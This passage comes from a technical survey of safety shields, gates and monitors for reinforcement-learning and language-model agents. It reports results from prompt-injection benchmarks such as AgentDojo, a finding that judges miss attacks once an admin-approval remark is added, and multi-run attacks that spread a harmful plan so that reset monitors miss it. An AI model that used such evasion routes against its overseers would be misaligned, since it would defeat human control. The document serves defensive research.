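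*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* builds its shields this way. A support is winning if some policy that sees only the observations is certain to avoid harm and reaches a goal with probability 1. The shield permits an action if every support that could follow it is winning. Beliefs with the same support are either all winning or all losing, whatever their probabilities. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) adds that every subset of a winning support is also winning, because a policy that works from every state in the support also works from every state in the subset. Ruling out states therefore never turns a winning support into a losing one.

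The safety proof is by induction. The true state is on the list at the start, and each update keeps it there. The shield never lets the list include an unsafe state, so the true state is never unsafe. The proof still holds if the agent has the disk error log and the shield doesn't, because the true state is on the shield's list whatever the agent knows.

As with a classical shield, the engineer must supply the set of transitions and observations that can occur. If the shield only has to prevent harm, this set can include extra ones that never occur. If it must also keep the agent out of dead ends, the set must be exact, because a transition that can't occur might be the only route to the goal. Even with an exact set, the shield can't make the agent pursue the goal. The paper proves that an agent reaches the goal if it keeps trying every permitted action in every situation that keeps recurring.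 A language-model agent that never runs *test restore* doesn't meet this condition, and it will stay safe without ever finishing.

### What happened when the shield was switched off

The paper tested its shields on six small grid tasks with hidden information. In one, the agent has to escape from a faster robot that it can see only at close range, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. When the robot could be in too many places, the shield blocked some moves and the agent scanned. The scan ruled out some of the robot's possible positions, much as a restore test rules out possible states.

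For one learning algorithm, the paper counted how often agents broke the safety rule. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation in each, and the counts are averages over the six tasks:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

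The sudden switch-off did badly because the agents had come to rely on the shield. In the gradual version, the probability that the shield intervened fell slowly to zero, so the agent occasionally took a bad action and learned from the penalty. The count of 27 is low partly because the shield was still running some of the time, but the drop from 502 to 5 afterwards suggests that the agents learned most of the rule. They still had no guarantee, and five violations would be too many if each one destroyed somebody's data.

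Giving agents the list of possible states without a shield was not enough to keep them safe. The list shows which states an agent may be in, but the agent still has to learn which actions lead to harm in those states.

### Splitting the shield into parts

With $n$ hidden states there can be up to $2^n-1$ belief supports, so these shields quickly become too large to compute. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the environment into smaller models, compute a shield for each, and permit only the actions that every shield permits. They can divide a grid into regions, for instance, or separate a rover's fuel from its position.

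Suppose the file server has ten directories, and each one's backup is known to be intact, known to be damaged, or could be either. A single shield for the whole server has to handle $3^{10}=59{,}049$ lists of possible states, while ten shields that cover one directory each have to handle only three lists each.

The parts must cover every state and include the states just beyond their borders. Under these conditions, Carr and colleagues prove, by induction over sequences of actions and observations, that no permitted sequence reaches an unsafe state. Their proof doesn't establish that the parts always have a permitted action in common, so a designer still needs a fallback for when they together block every action.

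The method made some larger tasks feasible. On a maze with 257 states, the time to compute a shield fell from 6,314 seconds to 1,504, and with 401 states only the divided version finished. The paper puts the gain in size at two orders of magnitude, but its list of computing times supports a smaller figure. The largest environment of known size has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest that a single shield could handle.

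### Which questions have an algorithm?

Splitting helps in practice, but the general problem is still hard. As *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) summarises, it is decidable whether some policy can reach a goal with probability 1, but the problem is complete for exponential time, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Risk budgets raise a harder question because they require the highest probability of harm that any policy can cause. An algorithm can compute this in polynomial time for an MDP, but Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can compute or even approximate it for every POMDP with no time limit. According to Fijalkow and colleagues, no algorithm can tell in general whether such a probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true.

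The source of the difficulty is easiest to see for an agent that observes nothing at all. Its plan is then just a sequence of actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$. Write $d_0$ for the starting distribution over hidden states, $M_a$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $\alpha$ for a vector with a 1 for each state from which one last command does harm and a 0 for every other. The agent can exceed a risk of $\xi$ if there is a sequence, of any length, with

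$$d_0^{T}M_{a_1}M_{a_2}\cdots M_{a_n}\alpha>\xi.$$

This is the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata, a standard undecidable problem that *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2025) uses in its own undecidability proof. A computer can try ever longer sequences and will eventually find one that exceeds $\xi$ if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever, because the beliefs along the way may never repeat. A finite search is enough for an MDP, because it has finitely many states and some memoryless policy reaches the maximum.

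The lowest probability of harm that a policy can achieve is easier to approximate than the highest. Fijalkow and colleagues report that an algorithm can approximate it in every POMDP, and *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) does so by turning the safety rule into a discounted reward. So an engineer can estimate how safe the best policy would be, but not, in general, how dangerous an arbitrary agent could become, which is what matters for a shield that has to contain such an agent.

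Despite this limit, the recursion over beliefs gives the exact answer when the number of steps is fixed, although the computation can grow exponentially. Without a time limit, an engineer can still calculate an upper bound on the damage by assuming that the agent sees the hidden state. This turns the problem into an MDP, and the bound holds because an agent that sees more can do at least as much damage. The bound may be far above the true value, and no algorithm can close that gap in every case.

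Some special cases are also solvable. Asadi and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm for environments where each visited state has some positive probability, however small, of being revealed. Fijalkow and colleagues give one for environments where the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The file server with the truthful backup tool meets that condition. It doesn't if the tool can give false confirmations, because a backup that starts with no copy and ends with "backup confirmed" can then lead to two states.

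### When two histories look the same

Control engineers have a test of whether the observations are good enough for a given rule, and it needs no probabilities. It comes from supervisory control, the theory of components that block events in systems such as production lines. Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On Observability of Discrete-Event Systems*, start from the set $L$ of all event sequences that the system can produce and the set $K$ of those that the designer wants to allow, where every beginning of an allowed sequence is also allowed. Let $P(s)$ be the part of sequence $s$ that the supervisor observes. The set $K$ is observable if, for any two sequences $s$ and $s'$ in $K$ with $P(s)=P(s')$ and any event $\sigma$ that the supervisor can block,

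$$s\sigma\in K\ \text{ and }\ s'\sigma\in L\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s'\sigma\in K.$$

$K$ is observable if two histories that look the same never require different decisions about the same event. A supervisor that allows exactly $K$ exists if and only if $K$ is observable and no event that the supervisor can't block leads out of $K$.

The rule "Delete only if an intact copy exists" fails the test. Let $s$ be a successful backup followed by a confirmation, and $s'$ a damaged backup followed by a confirmation. The two look the same to the supervisor, but the rule allows *delete* after $s$ and forbids it after $s'$, where it is also possible. The rule "Delete only after a restore test has printed 'match'" passes because the supervisor sees the restore test's result.

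When a rule fails, the designer has to forbid more, and there may be no single best way to do it. Suppose the supervisor can disable a *purge* command but can't see whether it has run, and a deletion is harmless only before a purge. The supervisor can allow either *purge* or deletions, but it must disable the other, because allowing both would make a deletion after a purge possible.

Since $K$ and $L$ are sets of whole histories, the condition doesn't use the Markov property. It applies to any environment and agent, whatever memory they have, as long as $L$ contains every history they can produce together.

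### Filters that learn their own summary

All of this assumes that someone can list the hidden states or the possible events, which isn't possible for a robot with a camera or an agent that reads web pages. Some researchers therefore train a neural network to produce the summary that an engineer would otherwise write as predicates.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a world model, a network that compresses observations into a list of numbers $z$, the latent state, and predicts how each action changes it. A classifier $\ell(z)$ is negative if a failure has happened. The filter then learns a safety value

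$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a\mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\},$$

where $z'$ is the next latent state. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable according to the model, and the filter takes over before the robot gets there. This is the safety game again, played inside a learned model. Added to a robot policy trained by imitation, the filter cut safety violations by 63.6%. But Nakamura and colleagues note that even an exact solution would give an assurance only relative to the data behind the world model and the classifier.

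Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when the latent state lacks information needed for safety. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that used both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter that used only the ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20.

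Accuracy scores gave little indication of this. A simple classifier correctly labelled 87% of moments as safe or unsafe from the ordinary camera's images, and 97% from infrared images. The cameras differed much more when Kim and colleagues estimated how much of the uncertainty about safety each image removes, which was 22% for the ordinary camera and 80% for infrared.

They then trained a third model to reconstruct both ordinary and infrared images from ordinary images alone. Its filter learned that lifting the pan helps, and did so in all 20 trials. But it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was, so it lifted the pan too early and at widely varying temperatures. Better training can help a filter use its observations, but it can't supply information missing from them.

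In the second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could show a spill but not whether one was coming. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had estimated the probability of a spill at below 20%. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

The remedy here was to use conformal calibration to choose a more cautious threshold. This method sorts the risk scores of $n$ past failures and sets the threshold at the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down. If a new failure comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the order. The failure therefore scores below the threshold and gets past the filter with probability at most $k/(n+1)\le\delta$.

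With a target of 12%, both filters let through 14% of the spills from full bottles, which is within the margin of error for 50 trials. When the bottles were empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed 60% of pours, while the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Lacking the touch sensor no longer caused extra spills, but it made the robot refuse most harmless pours.

### The price in refused actions

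Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove that some of these refusals are unavoidable. If two states have the same latent state, a filter that reads only the latent state and the action has to treat them alike. If the action is safe in one and unsafe in the other, the filter is wrong about one of them, however good its classifier is.

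Logs can show how many safe actions a filter must refuse. Similar latent states and actions can be grouped into cells, and the overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no logged unsafe action must refuse every cell that contains one, so it refuses at least that share of the safe actions. Suppose the file server logged 4,600 deletions, each after a single confirmation, and 100 of them lost data. If the latent state includes only the confirmation, all the deletions fall into one cell, and a filter that stops the 100 also stops the other 4,500. Once the latent state includes the result of a restore test, the overlap is zero.

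Mootz and colleagues compared three summaries in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid a block visible only in the camera image. They calibrated each filter to accept 2% of the unsafe actions:

| Summary | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards due to the block accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% |
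| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of the hazards overall, as expected from their calibration. But the first filter, which had no information about the block, accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. If an agent steered towards those hazards, this filter would accept much more than 2% of the hazards the agent met.

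For the same reason, the conformal proof doesn't cover every policy. The bound holds only if new hazards come from the same source as the calibration data, which in the maze came from random actions. When a planner controlled the ball, its proposals followed a different pattern, and Mootz and colleagues leave a bound for that case to future work. The bound also covers only a single step, so the risk grows with the length of the episode.

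In the planner test, the ball reached 72% of its goals with the separate safety network, the same as with no filter, and 39% and 32% with the other two filters. The ball was touching a wall at the end of 6% of episodes with the separate network, at most 1% with the other two filters, and 37% with no filter. These results come from one maze and one world model.

### Guardrails that read text

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the same idea to language-model agents. Their guardrail is a small language model with a billion parameters. It reads a text description of the situation and estimates whether the agent's next action will make a later failure unavoidable. If so, it replaces the action with a safer one. They trained it by reinforcement learning on simulated outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget, instead of on labels for harmful text.

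In a driving simulation, the guardrail reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it drove the car itself, compared with 85.2% for a controller that saw the true state and 31.7% for GPT-4o without special training. It was less reliable as a monitor, recognising 99% of the actions from which it could keep the car safe but only 56% of those from which it could not. In a shopping task, it stayed within the $50 budget in seven of eight cases, the same as GPT-4o. One trained guardrail improved the results of several driving agents without retraining, which is useful for a developer who changes models often.

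This evidence is purely experimental. Pandya and colleagues define the set of safe situations mathematically, but they don't prove that the trained guardrail keeps an agent inside it. Their summary covers a limited stretch of recent history, such as the model's context window, and for simplicity they assume it corresponds to a single state of the world. They mention that a stricter version would require every state consistent with the summary to be safe, which is the belief-support rule. On the file server, "copy" is by far the likelier state after the first confirmation, so a guardrail that uses a single best estimate would let the agent delete the directory without a restore test.

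## Which rules about past actions can be enforced?

Some safety rules avoid the problem of hidden states because they refer only to what the agent has done and what its tools have printed. An example is "Delete a directory only if the tool has confirmed a backup since the last edit." To enforce this rule, a component needs a correct record of edits and confirmations, which can be very short. It doesn't need to check whether the backup is intact.

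### An automaton for the backup rule

The record is "stale" at the start and after every edit, and "fresh" after every confirmed backup. A third value, "error", marks a broken rule:

| Record | Edit | Confirmed backup | *delete* | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stale | stale | fresh | error | stale |
| fresh | stale | fresh | fresh | fresh |

A gate is a program that allows or blocks each proposed command. It can enforce the rule by blocking *delete* whenever the record is stale. No other step leads to "error", so no agent behind the gate can break the rule. This argument uses no probabilities and no model of the server, so it doesn't depend on the Markov property.

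The automaton still has to match how the tools work. Suppose backups run in the background, and the agent edits a file after a backup starts but before the confirmation appears. The confirmation then refers to the old version, but the automaton still moves to "fresh". To avoid this, it needs extra states that record whether the agent has edited a file since the running backup began.

The Markov property matters once someone wants to train an agent under the rule or calculate probabilities. The record then has to become part of the state, like the confirmation bit earlier. Let $\delta(q,a,o)$ be the automaton's next state when the agent runs command $a$ with record $q$ and the tool prints $o$. If the server is an MDP with state $s$, then

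$$\Pr(s_{t+1}=s',\,q_{t+1}=q'\mid h_t,a)=\sum_{o:\ \delta(q_t,a,o)=q'}P(s',o\mid s_t,a).$$

The right-hand side depends on the history only through the pair $(s_t,q_t)$, so these pairs form an MDP. Adding $q$ can't make a non-Markov server Markov, but the gate still works on such a server.

### Writing the rule as a condition on the past

Designers don't have to draw the automaton by hand. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, attach a logical formula about the past to each action, and the agent may take the action only when its formula is true. The formulas use two operators for time, "in the previous step" and "since". The backup rule needs only the second:

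$$\varphi_{\text{delete}}=(\neg\,\text{edit})\ \mathsf{S}\ \text{confirmed}.$$

This formula is true if a confirmation appeared at some point and no edit has occurred since. The program doesn't have to search the history to evaluate it. If $c_t$ and $e_t$ stand for a confirmation and an edit at step $t$, the truth value $x_t$ follows from the previous one:

$$x_t=c_t\ \lor\ (\neg e_t\land x_{t-1}).$$

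The single bit $x_t$ is the automaton's record, where "true" means fresh. In general, the mask stores one truth value for each part of each formula, however long the history gets. Varricchione and colleagues add these values to the environment's state, as in the construction above, and prove that an agent trained on the combined MDP can learn the best of all policies that obey the mask. However, ten stored truth values can multiply the number of states by up to 1,024.

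A mask can provably restrict an agent exactly as any classical shield does, if it has access to the same information. But the mask's designer has to work out what each action requires. For the water tank, the designer must supply the 93-litre limit, whereas a shield calculates it from a model of the tank but needs much more computation.

In one test, an agent could earn reward by sailing back and forth over a checkpoint instead of completing laps. A standard learner did this and made no net progress. The agent learned to complete laps when a mask allowed each move only after the right checkpoint.

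### A safe action has to exist

A mask can forbid every action at once, and Varricchione and colleagues assume that this never happens. It can't happen on the file server, because *work* is always allowed. Other rules need a proof that some action always remains. Suppose a rule forbids repeating any command from the last $L$ steps, and the agent has $m$ commands. The rule blocks at most $L$ commands at a time, so at least one always remains if $L<m$. If $L\ge m$, the agent can run $m$ different commands in a row and then have none left that the rule allows.

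Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, automate such proofs for shields with a memory. Before deployment, a solver checks that for every observation $o$ and every shield state $h$, some action $a$ satisfies all the rules:

$$\forall o\ \forall h\ \exists a:\ \varphi(a,o,h).$$

The check always terminates if the current state and the action determine the next value of everything the rules mention. For a finite system such as the file server, we can answer the same question with the winning-region calculation.

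In one experiment, a robot had to avoid obstacles, and its shield also forbade repeating a recent move in the same place. With a memory of 100 steps and a coarse division of moves, the shield ran out of safe moves in 336 of 500 test episodes. With the finest division, it never ran out in 500 episodes, but the solver found situations where it would.

Remembering past actions improved the robot's results. Without its distance sensor, the robot collided in 78% of runs and reached its goal in 22%. Collision rules stopped the crashes, but the robot often moved back and forth until time ran out, and it reached the goal in only 40% of runs. Forbidding repeated moves raised this to 47%, and choosing the safe move closest to the proposed one raised it to 69%. About 1% of these runs ended in collisions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to gaps in what the shield's own sensors could detect.

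### Rules that no gate can enforce

Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor whose only power is to stop a program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. Such a monitor cannot enforce the rule "A confirmation must follow every payment." However long an agent works after paying, the confirmation could still come, so the monitor never has grounds to stop it.

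Edit automata, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker introduced in 2005, can enforce this rule because they can hold an action back and release it later. An edit automaton would withhold the payment until the agent issues the confirmation and then execute both.

A gate often can't delay an action when the agent waits for the result of each tool call. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) therefore studies gates that must allow, block or replace each action before it takes effect and can't undo it afterwards. The gate must prevent violations whatever the agent proposes, and it must leave every proposal unchanged as long as the agent's sequence of proposals obeys the rule. Ray proves that, for rules that at least one run can satisfy, such a gate exists exactly when the rule is a safety property and a program can decide whether any given finite history has already broken it.

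The payment rule illustrates the proof that a gate can enforce only safety properties. An agent that pays and then works forever without confirming breaks the rule. But at every step $n$, the gate has the same record and the same proposal as in a run where the agent confirms at step $n+1$. That second run obeys the rule, so the gate has to allow the proposal, and it therefore allows the whole forbidden run. Ray shows that randomising or replacing actions doesn't help. Conversely, a gate enforces a safety property by blocking exactly the actions that would complete a violation.

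As with classical shields, the proof covers agents that use their whole history. The theorem assumes that blocking an action is harmless. That assumption holds in Ray's model, because its rules refer only to executed actions, but not for the water tank.

A designer can often replace an unenforceable rule with a stricter one. For example, "After a payment, allow no other action until the agent confirms it" is a safety property, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever confirm. A risk budget can't be handled this way, because no single history can violate a limit on a probability.

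### Can a program check the rules in advance?

Practical rules also refer to data, as in "Send at most $500 to any recipient in one day." Ray gives the gate a counter for each recipient and day. The rule is then easy to enforce because the gate only has to look up one counter, add the new amount and check that the sum is at most $500.

Analysing a rule set before use can be much harder. A developer might want to know whether the rules can ever block anything, since a rule set that never does is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can test whether each is zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so one can write rules that execute one instruction of a program with each action and report a violation when the program halts. These rules can block something if and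 only if the program halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

The question becomes decidable if counters only go up, each recipient's counters are separate, and rules compare counters only with fixed numbers. With a limit of $500, all totals above 500 have the same effect, so only finitely many values need to be tracked. If any recipient's limit can be exceeded, it can be exceeded in a run with only that recipient. Spending caps, rate limits, "log in before access" and "send nothing after the user revokes access" all fit these restrictions. A daily limit needs no reset because each day has its own counter, but a trusted clock has to supply the date. If rules can compare counters with one another, the problem can become undecidable again.

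### Rules that depend on a judgement

All these results assume that the gate evaluates the conditions in its rules correctly. For the rule "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient", the gate can look up whether a recipient is approved, but deciding whether a text contains personal data requires judgement. If a language model classifies the text and has an independent 5% chance of missing each violation, the probability that at least one of 20 forbidden emails gets through is 64%.

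A stricter threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless emails. Ray uses a classical result on hypothesis tests to show that the information available to the judge determines the best possible trade-off between the two. No wrapper or combination of judges that uses the same information can do better. Thresholds chosen from labelled examples can limit missed violations, but only under assumptions about future cases.

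Ray had 23 language models rate the risk of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents. The models rated a randomly chosen attack goal as riskier than a randomly chosen ordinary task 66% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. For 8 of 11 models, adding a short remark that an administrator had approved the action increased the share of attack goals they missed by 20 to 60 percentage points.

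Another of Ray's tests used 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the user had requested one call and untrusted tool output had requested the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so in only 15 and rated both calls equally in the rest. A program that records where each instruction came from could use that record to distinguish the calls, without relying on a judge's rating.

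When a judgement updates the record of past events, as in *MENTOR*, mistaking one "backup failed" message for a success can make the gate permit every deletion until the next edit.

### The backup rule in three current systems

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, whose rules can require one tool call to come before or after another. Rules can also refer to the arguments of calls, earlier outputs and the current state of the tools. The backup rule "a confirmed backup before any deletion" is too weak because an old confirmation would still satisfy it after a new edit. The designer can fix this by adding a file system query that checks whether the directory has changed since its last backup.

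When the agent proposes a call, a solver checks whether the history with that call added has at least one continuation that obeys all the rules. If not, the model has to write a different call. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call that passes leaves at least one such continuation, but following it may depend on how the environment responds. Suppose an agent must close every file it opens, and closing requires a manager's approval. Opening a file passes the check because the manager might approve. If the manager refuses, the agent can't finish without breaking the rule. Treating the problem as a game against the environment would detect this risk before the agent opens the file.

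The tests used 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer, and 34 new tasks where the customer tries to get the agent to break policy. With Agent-C, every agent followed the policies in every run. This follows almost directly from the design, because the solver enforces the policies that the score measures, so the effect on completed work is more informative. On retail tasks, Agent-C raised the share completed within policy from 25.5% to 53.3% for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B and from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without Agent-C, Sonnet carried out the harmful request in 29% of the adversarial retail tasks.

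*MENTOR*, the game-based shield described earlier, uses temporal logic that looks forward. The backup rule becomes

$$(\neg\,\text{delete}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{confirmed})\ \land\ \mathsf{G}\big(\text{edit}\to(\neg\,\text{delete}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{confirmed})\big).$$

Here $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step", and $\neg\,\text{delete}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{confirmed}$ means that no deletion happens before a confirmation, which may never appear. Each directory has its own record, as does each travel route in Anand and colleagues' example, so a check on one doesn't authorise an action on another. A solver handles conditions on arguments, such as the permitted booking class.

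*MENTOR* also tracks unfinished duties. It can't force the agent to fulfil them. While any are open, it blocks the command that ends the task, up to a preset number of calls, and suggests a useful next call. On adapted airline tasks, the share that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 34% to 61%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks, it went from 23% to 26%, which is within the margin of error.

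In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of past events is the wrong record when several agents work at once. Their system, FORGE, stores a graph that links each event to later events it may have influenced. Designers write rules in Datalog, a logical query language that can follow chains of links of any length. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced it, directly or indirectly. In a test with a coding assistant, FORGE blocked the publication of code until security scans had covered every recent edit. This rule has the same form as the backup rule, with scans instead of backups.

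FORGE's guarantee requires that every relevant action pass through the monitor and that the recorded facts be accurate. Palumbo and colleagues consider superfluous edges harmless because such edges only lead to more blocking. That is true of a rule that blocks an action because of its upstream events. But if a rule requires an upstream approval, a superfluous edge could connect the action to an unrelated approval.

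Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on 164 customer-service tasks with three frontier models. The average share of tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 58% to 67% for airline tasks and from 72% to 75% for retail, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's share on the airline tasks fell from 76% to 68%. In a system where several agents query a drug database, FORGE prevented all unauthorised queries, and the answers stayed correct. Without it, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs.

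Protection against attacks had a larger downside. On AgentDojo, 14.1% of attacks succeeded against a GPT-4o agent that received regular reminders of its task. FORGE reduced this to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed dropped from 84% to 63%. The checks took less than a millisecond. Part of the effect of all three systems comes from how agents respond when the system blocks an action.

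### The monitor needs its own record

A gate that updates its record from executed commands and their outputs doesn't depend on the agent's transcript. If compaction removes an edit from the transcript, the agent may propose a deletion as if its backup were current. The gate's record still marks the backup as stale, so the gate blocks the deletion. In Wang and colleagues' email experiment, a gate with one bit for the user's approval would have stopped all the unauthorised deletions if every deletion had to pass through it.

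A monitor that reads the agent's shortened transcript would have no record of the edit, and neither would the agent. FORGE's graph avoids this if the call that writes the summary also passes through the monitor. The graph then records that the summary depends on every message it replaces, so if any of those messages is marked as untrusted, the summary is too.

Restarting the monitor is more dangerous, because its record may return to the initial value. This is harmless for the backup rule, because the record restarts as "stale", which blocks at least as much as the true value would, and the agent only has to make one extra backup. But no starting value works for a spending cap or for "send nothing after the user revokes access", so those records have to survive the restart. For example, a spending counter that restarts at zero permits the full amount again, and one that restarts at the limit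 permits no spending.

*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for agents that work unattended in a loop, finding and completing one task after another. The agent's memory carries over between runs, but widely used defences start afresh each time. An attacker can therefore spread a harmful plan over several runs so that each looks innocent. On the file server, one run might edit the files and a later one might delete them, citing a saved note about a confirmed backup.

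Wu and colleagues prove that a monitor can't detect such a plan if everything it observes has the same joint distribution in attacks and in harmless work. Its alarm depends only on those observations, so it goes off equally often in both cases, however capable the monitor is. Resetting the record doesn't necessarily make an attack undetectable, because the memory the agent recalls may still contain signs of it. But if the only evidence was in the discarded record, a more capable monitor can't recover it.

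A risk score that fades over time isn't enough either. Suppose the score after run $i$ is $\Xi_i=\max(r_i,\gamma\,\Xi_{i-1})$, where $r_i$ is the new evidence of an attack and $\gamma<1$. With $\gamma=0.8$ and a gate that closes at scores above 0.3, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.295 after five harmless runs, and the gate reopens. An attacker can wait that long, and the wait is the same however many runs the agent does in total.

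In Wu and colleagues' system, LoopHarness, $\gamma$ becomes 1 permanently once a fixed rule detects a breach, such as an agent relabelling untrusted content as trusted. The system also keeps counts of risky irreversible actions and resource-intensive checks, any restrictions on the agent's privileges, the memory log, and lists of rejected tasks and granted authorisations. Cryptographic checks reveal attempts to shorten the log or change the counters. A high-impact action or an inconclusive verifier result leads to closer review in the current run but doesn't raise the lasting score, because legitimate work would otherwise gradually shut the agent down.

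If every irreversible action passes through LoopHarness and its verifier detects violations with at least some fixed probability, the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions stays below a constant, no matter how many runs follow. In tests, 0.1% of attacks on the state that persists between runs succeeded, compared with 88% to 98% against other defences. Without an attack, the agent completed 96.9% of its target tasks. The other defences weren't built to track that state, so the gap doesn't measure protection against attacks within a single run.

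## What changes when the agent can see that it was blocked?

When a gate blocks a call, the surrounding program usually reports the block to the agent. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), a rejection message replaces the tool's output, and the agent uses it to plan its next step. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its interface, the guardrail also returns a short explanation. The agent may then propose another action from the same state, up to a fixed number of times.

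A block leaves the environment as it was but changes the transcript. A memoryless policy would choose again with the same probabilities, because the state is the same. A history-dependent policy now chooses from $\pi(\cdot\mid h,a,m)$, where $a$ is the blocked proposal and $m$ is the message. $\pi$ is still the same function, but transcripts recorded without a gate never contain $m$, so they can't show what the agent does after a block.

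### Guarantees that cover every reaction

Many guarantees in the previous sections are policy-independent: they hold for every policy behind the shield, so they already cover any reaction to a block. Examples are the guarantees from classical and pessimistic shields, gates that enforce safety properties, and certificates valid for every controller. These guarantees still require their usual conditions to hold for whatever the agent tries after a block.

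Other results are policy-specific, because they describe how one agent behaved under one set of conditions. Examples are the share of tasks an agent completes, the share of its calls that a gate blocks, and the rate at which it breaks rules without a gate.

The same experiment often produces both results that hold for every policy and results that are specific to one. Reddy and colleagues tested gates on 50 airline customer-service tasks. One gate checks the database and blocks any cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. It does so for every model unless the gate itself crashes, in which case their program lets the call through. With four such gates, the success rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a replication with new random seeds found almost the same gain. This gain is policy-specific because it depends on what the agent does after a refusal. On one task, the agent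 kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues also note that part of the gain may come from the reason given in the refusal message, not from the block.

### Two systems that look the same without a gate

Ray proves that logs recorded without a gate can't determine the best trade-off between safety and interference. The proof compares two systems, A and B. In each, an agent makes two proposals, and a judge gives every proposal the same score, so the judge is equally accurate in both.

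1. The first proposal is a violation with probability $q$ in both systems.
2. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is harmless in both systems. Without a gate, A and B therefore behave identically.
3. If the gate blocks the first proposal, the second is harmless in A. In B it is a violation with probability $p$.

Suppose that no violation may get through. Since the scores don't help, the gate has to block every first proposal. In A it can then allow the second, but in B it has to block that one too. The expected number of harmless proposals blocked per episode is

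$$F_A=1-q,\qquad F_B=(1-q)+(1-p).$$

With $q=0.2$ and $p=0.5$, this is 0.8 in A and 1.3 in B. A method that uses only ungated logs and judge scores receives the same data from both systems and gives the same answer, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 for one of them, no matter how many logs it has.

The mistake can also reduce safety. An engineer who believes the system is A will block only the first proposal. If the system is actually B, half of the episodes then end in a violation, compared with 20% without any gate.

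Ray also works through an example in which the scores are informative. The first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time, and 80% of these proposals are violations. The other 60% get a low score, and 20% of them are violations. Allowing a proposal ends the episode, while blocking it leads to one more proposal, which always gets a low score. If the gate blocks only high scores, the remaining risk estimated from the logs is $0.6\times 0.2=12\%$. But the proposal that follows a block is a violation with probability 0.6, so the true risk is $0.12+0.4\times 0.6=36\%$.

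After the gate blocks a low-score proposal, the next proposal is a violation only 2% of the time. A gate that stores the score it blocked can distinguish this case from others with the same new score. To keep the risk at 5%, the best gate with this memory blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

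### What the paired reruns found

To look for such reactions in a real agent, Ray ran a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on AgentDojo, with malicious instructions hidden in the tool outputs. A second model judged each call, and the gate dropped calls whose risk score reached a threshold. Each condition used the same 949 combinations of task and attack:

| Judge | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
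|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3 billion parameters, threshold 0.5 | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, threshold 0.7 | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |

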